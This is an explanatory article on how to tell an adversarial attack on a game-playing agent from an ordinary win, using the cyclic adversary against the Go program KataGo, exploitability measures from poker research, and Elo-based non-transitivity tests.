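# What counts as an adversarial attack on a game-playing agent

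## The question and the Go case that raised it

An adversarial attack on a game-playing agent is a way of playing that beats one particular agent through a specific flaw in its play, without needing greater skill at the game. An agent here is a program that chooses moves. The word "adversarial" comes from image recognition, where small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a good classifier mislabel it. Researchers later applied the term to opponents in games. The line between an attack and an ordinary win is not fully settled, because the recorded result is the same in both cases.

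Most of the argument concerns the board game Go and one program that plays it, KataGo. David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In this field, the fixed agent under attack is called the victim, and the agent that trains to beat it is the adversary. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the team judged far stronger than the best human players. But the adversary loses to amateurs, and the team posted a novice's victories over it on a web page, *Human games*.

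In the summer of 2026, two professionals described different ways of beating Go programs. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July match, The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months, and he played with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". A month later Ke Jie, who holds eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing like fools, with messy moves that the program follows until its position collapses. He called this a bug and contrasted it with winning on strength, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Researchers have tried to make that distinction precise, though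 Ke's livestream was not itself an experiment.

### Policies, networks and search

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A policy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probabilities of its moves, in every situation. KataGo's policy combines a neural network with a search procedure.

The network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning. KataGo trains both through self-play, meaning games against itself. The policy head learns to imitate the moves that the search prefers, and the value head learns to predict who wins. The network's training data therefore consists mostly of positions that arise when a player faces a copy of itself.

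The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At a position $x$ where it is the program's own turn, it takes the move to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \cdot \hat\pi(x)[c] \cdot \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value estimates at $c$ and below it, $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions already examined in a branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves with high value estimates so far, and the right-hand term favours moves that have a high policy probability but few examined positions. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it and the network evaluates it. When the search ends, the program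 usually plays the move with the largest branch.

A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move. With one visit, it does no real search and plays straight from the policy head. KataGo's best network of 2022 was about as good as a top-100 European player at that setting. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays better than the best humans with 128 visits. KataGo had 4,096 visits in the games that produced the 97.3% result.

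On the opponent's turns, ordinary search applies the same formula with the signs reversed, picking moves that look worst for the program. It uses the program's own network to do this, so it treats the opponent as a copy of the program, which is exactly right in self-play.

### A cyclic attack on the board

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, or "alive", because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that can neither secure two such points nor escape is "dead", and players often leave it on the board because its owner cannot save it.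 Either side may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The side with more territory wins, where territory is roughly the points a side occupies or encloses. White gets a few extra points (6.5 in these experiments) to make up for moving second.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary sets up a small group of stones that looks dead. The victim surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. If the victim doesn't defend the ring before it is too late to save, the adversary can capture all of it. Meanwhile, the adversary has to hold enough of the rest of the board for this one capture to decide the game.

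Kellin Pelrine, an expert-level player on the research team, analysed one such game for the paper and for the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White with 600. The adversary opened poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. Pelrine thought that a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began a small square group in one quarter of the board that would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. The team suspects that this helped the adversary later, because Black was already so strong in the centre that KataGo could leave several White moves there unanswered.

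At move 74 White began using its "dead" stones for an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves it gradually closed in on Black's stones in the top left, which came to form the ring. Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until White's move 189 removed the last chance. The saving moves were not deep, and Pelrine thought a person with a few months of Go experience might have found one. Play went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

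KataGo's win estimates reveal the error only late in the game. In the games it loses this way, the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often a single move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In another game on the website, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It dropped below 1% again by move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and fell for good at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. A ko fight, in which the two sides take turns recapturing at the same spot, was under way, so the position was unsettled. Even so, a sound evaluation of a nearly finished game should not jump between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat.

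Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge whether a group is safe when it loops around and connects to itself, and such groups are normally very rare. In December 2022 he began adding positions with these groups to KataGo's training, but the network of May 2024 was still vulnerable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new cyclic adversary that won 56% of its games against that network, which played at 65,536 visits.

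### What the attacker may do

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. Wang and colleagues took theirs from earlier work by Adam Gleave and others on simulated robots. The attacker plays one side of the game and tries to win by ordinary play, which in Go means placing stones or passing. This rules out tampering with what the opposing agent observes, the method used in most earlier attacks on agents of this type.

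The victim, KataGo, has a fixed policy, so it does not learn from one defeat before the next game. This matches the common case in which a developer trains a model and then releases it unchanged. It also lets the attacker practice without limit against an opponent that never adapts, which few human players would allow.

The attacker also has gray-box access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read the network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or compute gradients. Gradients would show how a small change to a position alters the output. These restrictions are self-imposed in KataGo's case, since anyone can download the weights.

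### How the adversary learns

The attack keeps most of KataGo's own training procedure and changes the opponent, the search, the starting point and the order of difficulty.

The adversary trains through victim-play instead of self-play. It plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from the positions on its own turns, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.

The search must also change, because an ordinary search would treat KataGo as a copy of the adversary, and the two have little in common. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote an adversarial version of tree search. At its own turns, the adversary uses the formula above, with counts that leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. At KataGo's turns, it feeds the position to KataGo's network and samples a move from the policy head's probabilities. Suppose that KataGo's ring is in danger, that only one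 reply saves it, and that the policy head gives 95% to another move. An ordinary search with a sound network would find the saving reply and reject the plan. In the adversarial search, the plan succeeds about nineteen times in twenty, so the adversary goes ahead. Gray-box access thus helps the adversary win by letting it search for moves that work against KataGo's likely replies, including moves that would fail against a good reply.

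Sampling from the policy head closely models KataGo without search, but underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. A more faithful variant runs a full search for the victim at each of its turns within the adversary's search, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The team mostly used the faster method, and the adversary lost some games as a result. Pelrine examined ten of the adversary's losses. In all of them, it had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but did not. This was partly because its search had predicted that KataGo would not defend, so it appeared safe to delay the capture.

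The adversary's network starts from random weights. The threat model forbids copying KataGo's weights, and the team also avoided them because a network that starts as KataGo might just become a better KataGo, whereas a random one has to find its own way to win. However, a random player loses practically every game to a strong one, and the network can learn very little from results that are all losses. KataGo's training method reduces this problem by also training the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end, which it can learn even from lost games. The method does not require a random start, and Tseng and colleagues usually began from an existing adversary and trained it further against a new victim.

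The team handled the rest of the difficulty with a curriculum of gradually stronger victims. KataGo's developer has released networks from its whole training history, so the team could start with an early, weak network without search and move on once the adversary won more than half its games. The curriculum included ten weaker networks before the strongest one. The team then raised the strongest network's visits, mostly by doubling, up to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before each further increase. All these victims had a patch that restricted passing, because an earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon.

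The adversary learned the ring strategy on its own during training. Pelrine sampled games from every stage of it and found no strategy a human could understand in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was trapping large groups that were short of liberties, only some of which were rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. It still struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to build rings whose capture was more moves away, too far ahead for a moderate search to detect in time.

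### When does a win count as an attack?

Wang and colleagues grant at the start that KataGo must have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as large as Go. Showing that some opponent can beat it is therefore not a discovery. They mainly measure how often the adversary wins and how much time it needs to train and play. Without the second measure, anyone could train a copy of KataGo for longer than the victim, or let it search deeper, and present the resulting wins as an attack. They call this case "degenerate". The stronger copy would win by playing ordinary Go better, which would show only that the victim was weaker.

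A limit on training compute is not enough to define an attack, though. Somebody might invent a more efficient training method and produce, in a fraction of KataGo's training time, a program that simply plays better Go. It would meet any such limit, but Wang and colleagues write that they "would hesitate to classify it as an attack". KataGo itself is an example. Wu's improvements made its training several orders of magnitude more efficient than that of earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after a fairly short training run. It would be odd to call this progress in computer Go an attack on ELF OpenGo.

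So two programs could each beat KataGo in 97 games out of 100, using the same amount of compute, and only one of them be an adversary in the intended sense. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and that third player beats the adversary. They write that such a cycle "suggests" that the adversary exploits a specific weakness, which leaves room for other kinds of evidence.

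Tseng and colleagues approach the same boundary from the defender's side, by defining robustness. They call an agent robust if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not, if training an adversary that beats it takes a large amount of computation, and, more speculatively, if it can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The first condition uses human play as a standard, which neither a limit on computation nor a cycle of results does.

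Besides a limit on computation, the two papers use or imply five tests for whether a win is an adversarial attack:

- Exploitability: the adversary scores more against the victim than any player could score against perfect play.
- Non-transitivity: the adversary beats the victim but loses to players whom the victim beats.
- Fair conditions: the victim plays at full strength under the rules it trained for, and the attacker has no powers beyond those that the threat model grants.
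- Controls: comparison with trivially simple opponents, or with a victim that differs in one respect, traces the wins to a particular flaw.
- Human judgement: the victim loses through mistakes that a competent person would avoid, by a strategy that people can understand and repeat.

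## Exploitability: why being beatable is not enough

Exploitability is the easiest of the five tests to pass, because every Go program so far almost certainly has an opponent that can exploit it. The test still matters because exploitability also measures how badly a policy can lose.

### Best response and exploitability

Take a two-player zero-sum game in which the victim plays a fixed policy $\pi$, and let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be the average payoff of an opponent who plays $\sigma$ against it. A best response to $\pi$ is any opponent policy that makes this payoff as large as possible. Perfect play, from the victim's side, is a policy that keeps the payoff of its own best response as small as possible. The payoff that remains is the value of the game for the opponent:

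$$v=\min_{\pi'}\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi')$$

The exploitability of $\pi$ is what a best response earns beyond that:

$$e(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)-v$$

Exploitability is zero for perfect play and positive for everything else. When two perfect players meet, neither can gain by changing only its own policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If the game treats both sides alike, or if the players play each side equally often, $v=0$ and exploitability equals the best response's average winnings.

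Published exploitability figures follow slightly different conventions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a Princeton doctoral thesis, gives each player a separate figure, as in the formula above. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) averages those gains, so in a two-player game its figure is half the *ApproxED* figure for the same pair of policies.

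Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and suppose that the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The simplest opponents then do as follows:

| Opponent's policy | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
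| Always scissors | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixes these moves earns a weighted average of the three payoffs, so nobody can do better than 0.25, and "always paper" is a best response. The value of the game is zero, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even against everyone. The victim's exploitability is the difference, 0.25.

But "always paper" loses every game to "always scissors", so its exploitability is 1, the maximum. The victim beats "always scissors" by 0.25 a game on average. A best response can therefore be far easier to exploit than the player it beats, and these three policies form a cycle of the kind that Wang and colleagues look for in Go.

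A best response is also specific to one victim. If the victim moves its extra quarter from rock to paper, "always paper" earns nothing and "always scissors" becomes the best response. Martin and Sandholm describe this as a general difficulty for learning programs, because a small change in one player's policy can completely change the best response to it, and a program that had learned the old one has to start again.

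### The argument that a winning opponent shows nothing new

As Wang and colleagues grant, KataGo must have weak spots. An objection to the whole line of research follows from this, and it has three steps:

1. Play in a game as large as Go is imperfect.
2. For every imperfect policy, there is an opponent who exploits it.
3. So anyone who presents a winning opponent has shown only what everybody already knew.

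The size of Go, which has approximately $10^{172}$ possible states, supports the first step. It doesn't prove that a given program makes mistakes, since a program could play perfectly without anyone being able to check. We know that KataGo's older networks make mistakes because later ones beat them. The strongest network at any given time very probably makes mistakes too.

The second step is true by definition if "imperfect" means that exploitability is above zero. In ordinary speech, "imperfect" covers more. A Go program that wins by three points when it could have won by ten has played imperfectly, but the smaller margin doesn't matter if only the result counts.

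The third step goes from "scores more than the value of the game" to "wins", which follows only under certain conditions. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by taking one counter, because a player who has to move with three left loses against correct play.

Suppose the opponent moves first. A competent opponent then wins every game, even against a perfect victim. The value of the game to the first player is 1, so the victim's exploitability as second player is zero, and the opponent's 100% win rate reveals no flaw in the victim's play.

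When the victim moves first, nobody can beat it if it takes one counter and plays correctly from there. It might misplay a pile of five, but no opponent can make that pile occur. If the victim instead takes two counters by mistake in 1% of its games, a best response wins only that 1%. The victim is exploitable, yet no opponent who always moves second wins more games than it loses. The best response comes out ahead only if each player moves first equally often, in which case it wins 50.5% of the games.

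So in a game without draws or chance, the objection holds if the players play each seat equally often and the victim sometimes makes a mistake that turns a winning position into a losing one, provided an opponent can steer it into that position. If perfect play leads to a draw, a mistake from either seat that turns the draw into a loss is enough.

In a card game, "beating" someone can only mean winning on average, since bad players win some hands. If the cards or the rules put the opponent's seat at a disadvantage of 0.10 a game, a best response to a policy whose exploitability is 0.05 still loses 0.05 a game on average.

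KataGo meets the conditions. Nobody knows which colour has the theoretical win on a full-size board with 6.5 points of compensation, but this hardly matters for an adversary that plays both colours equally often. If the adversary wins well over half of its games, it wins some from the theoretically lost side, which means KataGo lost those games from a won position. The objection is therefore correct that some opponent with a winning record against KataGo had to exist.

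### What finding the flaw adds

However, an opponent that wins only 50.5% of the time would satisfy this argument, and the argument gives no way to find one. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and colours shared equally, an opponent's win rate $p$ implies an exploitability of at least $2p-1$. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which gives a lower bound of about 0.95 out of a possible 1. The three steps above do not predict a flaw of that size in a program that plays better than any human.

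They also don't predict that anyone could find it. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train the program out of them, so any that remain might be very hard to find. Theory also supports that hope, since idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited these weaknesses.

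The attack added an actual opponent, found with a feasible amount of computation (the cyclic adversary took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo's own training). Wang and colleagues also gave the opponent's game records to David Wu for use in KataGo's training. A proof that a winning opponent exists would not have produced those records.

### Computing a best response exactly

In a small game, a computer can find the best response and no attack is necessary. Once the victim's policy is fixed, its moves are like rolls of a die with known odds, and the opponent faces a one-player problem. The computer solves it backwards from the end of the game. Write $V(x)$ for the most that the opponent can expect from position $x$, and $c$ for a position one move later. Then

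$$V(x)=\max_{c}V(c)\quad\text{on the opponent's turn,}\qquad V(x)=\sum_{c}\pi(c\mid x)\,V(c)\quad\text{on the victim's turn.}$$

In games with hidden cards, the opponent must also choose the same move in all positions it cannot tell apart. Researchers call each set of such positions an information state.

Computing exact exploitability is practical only for games with few enough information states. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed it for four games. The smallest, Kuhn poker, is a toy game with 12 information states. Leduc poker has 936, and two small board games with hidden moves have more than 20 million each. The researchers did not compute exact values for Liar's Dice with five dice, which has at least $2.9\times10^{20}$.

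In September 2026, Li and colleagues measured exact exploitability in programs that had not been trained to reduce it. They had a language model write and improve search procedures for many games, selecting for results against other programs, and then measured exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a version of Liar's Dice small enough for the exact calculation. One component tried to guess the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's moves. Adding it to the best combination of the other components raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. They suggest that a worst-case opponent can use its moves to mislead a program that draws inferences from them. The same component may help in ordinary matches, which is a good reason to measure the worst case separately.

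### Local best response in poker

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is far too large for exploitability to be computed exactly. Each of two players holds two private cards, and five shared cards are turned face up over the course of the hand. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold, call, or raise by any number of remaining chips. Before the deal, one player pays a forced bet called the big blind and the other pays half as much. The version played in the annual computer poker competition has over $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with $10^{14}$ for the variant with fixed bet sizes. Researchers had been able to measure exploitability in the fixed-bet variant since 2011.

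For the larger game, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces a substitute that takes less computation, called local best response. It is an opponent that plays ordinary legal poker but can query the victim's strategy. It starts by assigning equal probability to every private hand the victim could hold, given the opponent's own cards. After each of the victim's actions, it multiplies the probability of every hand by how often the victim would have acted that way with that hand, and rescales. The result is the exact probability of each hand given the victim's play so far.

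It then picks its own action by looking one step ahead, on the assumption that both players will simply check or call from then on. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $a$ the amount it must pay to call and $w$ its chance of winning if the hand plays out. Calling is worth

$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)a$$

A raise of $b$ can also win the pot at once. If the victim folds with probability $f$, and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold, the raise is worth

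$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(a+b)\big]$$

Local best response takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is positive. Its average winnings over many hands are the estimate of exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested local best response on four competition programs: two earlier entries from the University of Alberta, and the programs that came second and third in 2016. Each solved a simplified game, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes, and then translated the solution back to real poker. In competition the programs looked almost equal, and every match among the top three of 2016 ended within 0.024 big blinds a hand. Against local best response, the tested programs lost several big blinds a hand. A program that folds every hand loses only 0.75, so it is much less exploitable than any of the four.

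### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on knowledge specific to poker, namely a list of possible private hands and a rough rule for predicting how the rest of a hand will go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2022) tried to replace this knowledge with learning so that the method would work in other games. They trained a neural network to play against one fixed agent and combined it with a tree search that uses the agent's own policy to predict its replies. The network replaces the poker rule by estimating how the game will go from each position. They called the method approximate best response and tested it in several two-player zero-sum games against various agents, including some built on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose self-play method KataGo follows.

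Wang and colleagues report that in Go the learned opponent won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. If the players played each colour equally often, these win rates correspond to exploitabilities of at least 0.80 and 0.30. The victim was a private replica of AlphaZero, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. Partly because they are unsure that it is superhuman, they emphasise their results against their own victim, which still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move.

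The method closely resembles the one behind the cyclic attack. Both use AlphaZero-style training and increase the victim's search step by step.

Training a fresh opponent has since become a routine way to test policies in large games. Yu and colleagues did this for the three games in which they could not compute exploitability: Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em. For each finished policy, they trained a new opponent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every opponent had the same network design and trained for 10,000 update steps, to make the comparison between policies fair. In hold'em, both sides were limited to 16 actions, so the test did not cover weaknesses against other bet sizes.

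Ding applied the same idea to video games. He argues that much of the field tests programs against fixed opponents or in a few games with human experts, which shows little about how a program fares against an opponent that studies it and adapts. He used five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, each cut off after 300 steps to save computation. For each finished policy, he trained a new opponent to play against it using DQN, a standard algorithm. The policies from Ding's methods, which aim at a Nash equilibrium, held up considerably better than those from two established alternatives.

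### Why every such figure is a lower bound

Exploitability refers to the best of all possible opponents. Whatever opponent $\sigma$ a researcher actually produces can do at most that well:

$$e(\pi)\ \geq\ u(\sigma,\pi)-v$$

A measured exploitability figure can be too low by any amount, but it can't be too high, except through luck in a finite number of games. Yu and colleagues state this about their trained opponents, and add that the gap depends on how well the training went. Because any one opponent may underestimate exploitability, it helps to try several and keep the highest score. One of Martin and Sandholm's methods does this by maintaining a collection of candidate best responses and taking the best of them at each step.

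The gap can be enormous. Lisý and Bowling show this with a program whose exploitability they could work out on paper. It calls every bet, whatever its cards, and each player has 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out, then bet everything if winning is more likely than not. That happens in half the hands, and the bet wins three quarters of the time, so the average profit is $\tfrac12\times(\tfrac34-\tfrac14)\times200=50$ big blinds a hand.

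Local best response wins nothing from this program when it can only fold or call. When it can also bet the size of the pot or everything, it wins 34 big blinds a hand. It falls short of the full 50 because it is greedy, and bets everything as soon as it is ahead instead of waiting for the remaining cards. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet, it won 49, and when it could bet only in the last round, it won 50. All four results are estimates of the program's exploitability, and a researcher who had only the first would think the program unbeatable.

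Even the ranking of two programs can change with the attacker. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that calls half the time and otherwise raises at random. It loses 7.1 big blinds a hand to the version that only folds and calls, so by that measure the program that always calls is safer. It loses 23.1 to the version that can bet in any round, and by that measure the program that always calls is worse. Lisý and Bowling suggest that a strategy which does substantially better against local best response is probably closer to perfect play. That may be right for programs of the same general design, but the inequality doesn't support it.

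Yu and colleagues checked approximate exploitability against direct matches between policies. The two rankings broadly agreed, which they take as some evidence that the approximation is informative. This seems like weak evidence, because two measurements can agree on which policy is better and both miss most of what a true best response would win. The poker programs of 2016 were nearly level in direct matches, even though each was losing whole big blinds to an opponent that none of them had played.

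### Does anything other than exploitability matter?

There is some case for the view that exploitability is the only property worth caring about, and that the word "attack" adds nothing to it. Timbers and colleagues used nearly the same procedure as Wang and colleagues, but the former presented it as a measurement and the latter as an attack. Exploitability also has an exact definition that doesn't mention flaws, tricks or human judgement. And a program with zero exploitability would be safe from both tricks and superior skill, so its developer wouldn't need to tell them apart.

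Taken literally, however, the position implies that a poker program that folds every hand is better than all four programs that Lisý and Bowling tested. Nobody would enter the folding program in a competition, because it loses 0.75 big blinds a hand to any opponent who stays in. Worst-case results matter a great deal if a dedicated attacker is likely to turn up, and less if the program will mostly meet ordinary players.

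The more serious problem is that you can't tell from an exploitability figure why the victim loses. A Go program of modest amateur strength might lose 97% of its games to KataGo. Its exploitability would then be at least 0.94, about the same as the figure for KataGo against the cyclic adversary. But the amateur program would lose to any strong player because it is worse at Go in general. KataGo beats all of those players and loses to the cyclic adversary because it misjudges one kind of group. The amateur program's developer therefore needs to make it stronger overall, whereas KataGo's developer already has a strong program and needs to find its specific flaw.

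Researchers who did find the cause of a program's losses had to make further comparisons, because the total loss alone would have fitted other explanations equally well. Lisý and Bowling varied the bets that local best response could use, and saw that bets missing from a program's simplified game added comparatively little to its losses. They concluded that most of the damage came from treating different hands as the same. Li and colleagues found the misleading component by switching parts of the program on and off.

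Exploitability can also hide progress. The earlier adversary that got KataGo to pass too soon won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, but lost all 1,000 games against the version with the passing patch, which showed that the patch had fixed that flaw. But the cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched version, also without search, so the lower bound on exploitability was as high after the patch as before it. While one attack wins nearly every game, finding other attacks or fixing other flaws barely changes this figure. A developer who looked only at exploitability would have concluded that the patch did nothing.

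## Non-transitivity: beating the victim while losing to weaker players

Exploitability involves only the victim and whoever beats it. The non-transitivity test adds a third player. Write $p(X,Y)$ for the share of games that $X$ wins against $Y$ when they play both colours equally often. An adversary $A$ passes the test against a victim $V$ if there is a baseline opponent $B$ for which

$$p(A,V)>\tfrac12,\qquad p(V,B)>\tfrac12,\qquad p(B,A)>\tfrac12.$$

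A cycle shows that something besides general skill decides at least one of the three pairings. If skill were a single quantity and the more skilled player always won more often, $A$ would have to be more skilled than $V$, $V$ more than $B$, and $B$ more than $A$, which is impossible. A program that merely played better Go than KataGo would beat $B$ as well.

### Amateurs against the adversaries

A member of the research team, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues report that the same person also beat the pass-attack adversary, which gets KataGo to pass too soon, by overwhelming margins. Both adversaries searched with their usual 600 visits.

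Because a few games by one person are weak evidence, the team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is still novice level. Kyu grades go down from about 30 for a beginner to 1 as players improve, and dan grades then go up. GnuGo, an old free program far weaker than KataGo, ranks at 10 to 11 kyu on the same server.

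That leaves KataGo's own results against novices. Here the team relies on estimates of KataGo's strength, and nobody seriously doubts the outcome.

A server rank can understate or overstate a bot's strength. People can play a bot repeatedly and adjust to it while it stays the same, which may have made the adversary's rank too low. They also concentrate less online than in a tournament, which may have made it too high. Wang and colleagues raise both points about the ranks of KataGo bots, and both apply equally to the adversary's rank.

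The team names one significant imperfection in these tests. The adversary's search needs a model of its opponent, and against people it used KataGo's network without search, so it planned for replies that KataGo would make but a person might not. They conjecture that an accurate model would not have helped much, because the adversaries transfer poorly even from one KataGo network to another. For much of its training, the pass-attack adversary won over 90% of its games against both the newest network and an older one. It later specialised so much against the newest that its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

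This supports the conjecture, since the adversary can search with the right model when it faces another KataGo network. But a human novice differs from KataGo far more than two KataGo networks differ from each other. A direct test would be to train a network to imitate 17-kyu players and let the adversary use it as the opponent model in its search. Still, KataGo at full strength beats practically every human who plays ordinary Go, so any of these people who beats the adversary completes the cycle. An accurate model would have to raise the adversary from 17-kyu strength to a level where it beats all of them to remove the cycle.

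A cycle can also occur among programs alone. Tseng and colleagues took the KataGo network that had lost to the cyclic adversary and trained it further against a series of adversaries, including that one. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat this defended version in 66% of their games. Yet the defended version lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. So the cyclic adversary beats the original network, the original network beats the defended one, and the defended one beats the cyclic adversary.

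### The size of the cycle in Elo points

An Elo rating is a one-number scale of strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the win rate. A player with a lead of $d$ points should win a share $p$ of the games, where

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d=400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of winning, and an Elo lead is proportional to the logarithm of those odds. A 97% win rate means odds of about 32 to 1 and a lead of about 600 points. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits gives a lead of 623 points.

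Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits is more than 600 points above the world's top-ranked human. On a single scale, the adversary would therefore be over 1,200 points above the best human, but its results against people put it below GnuGo. GnuGo is 2,099 points below the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues attacked, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is stronger than that replica. The two ratings for the adversary therefore differ by at least 2,700 points. This figure is rough because Elo differences this large are hard to measure, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

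Even a low win rate can be far higher than a player's rank would predict. The cyclic adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program it had never trained against. A member of the team compared this with human ratings in a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay explaining the attack. Anyone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would be rated about 3,250, high enough for the top 250 in the world. "But our adversary loses to a weak amateur (myself)", the team member added. ELF OpenGo still wins the match easily, so there is no cycle and the adversary fails the test defined above.

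A graded measure avoids this cut-off at one half. Let $d(X,Y)$ be the Elo lead that corresponds to $X$'s win rate against $Y$, and add the leads around the triangle:

$$C=d(A,V)+d(V,B)+d(B,A).$$

If each player had a rating $r$ that explained all the results, this would be $(r_A-r_V)+(r_V-r_B)+(r_B-r_A)=0$. For the Go cycle, only one of the three win rates comes from a large number of games, and the other two below are assumptions:

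| Pairing | First player's win rate | Basis | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 97.3% | measured, 1,000 games | +623 |
| KataGo against novice | 99.9% | assumed | +1,200 |
| Novice against adversary | 90% | assumed | +382 |

The sum is about 2,200 points. If KataGo beat the novice in only 99% of games and the novice beat the adversary in 60%, the sum would still be about 1,490. For the cycle among programs, the sum is about 1,250, assuming the defended network beats the adversary in 95% of games.

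No matter how we rate the three players, the errors in the three predicted leads must add up to $C$. At least one prediction must therefore be wrong by $C/3$ or more, which is about 735 points for the values in the table. An error of that size could mean predicting an even match when one player wins 98.6% of the time.

A 100% win rate gives infinite odds, so for a perfect record the sum should use the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. The cyclic adversary won 1,048 straight games against the patched KataGo without search, which puts the lower end at a win rate of about 99.65%, or a lead of 980 Elo points.

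A large sum also doesn't prove that a cycle exists. Suppose $X$ beats $Y$ in 60% of games, $Y$ beats $Z$ in 60%, and $X$ beats $Z$ in 99%. The order is consistent, but the sum is −657 because $X$'s lead over $Z$ is much bigger than the two smaller leads combined. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are typically like this, transitive in that they have few cycles, but not additive. The three win rates are therefore worth reporting along with the sum.

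### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a definition that covers a whole population of players. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be a score for $v$ against $w$, with $\phi(v,w)=-\phi(w,v)$. The Elo lead above is one such score. A game is transitive if every score is a difference between two ratings, $\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$. It is cyclic if every player breaks even on average against the population:

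$$\int\phi(v,w)\,dw=0\quad\text{for every player }v.$$

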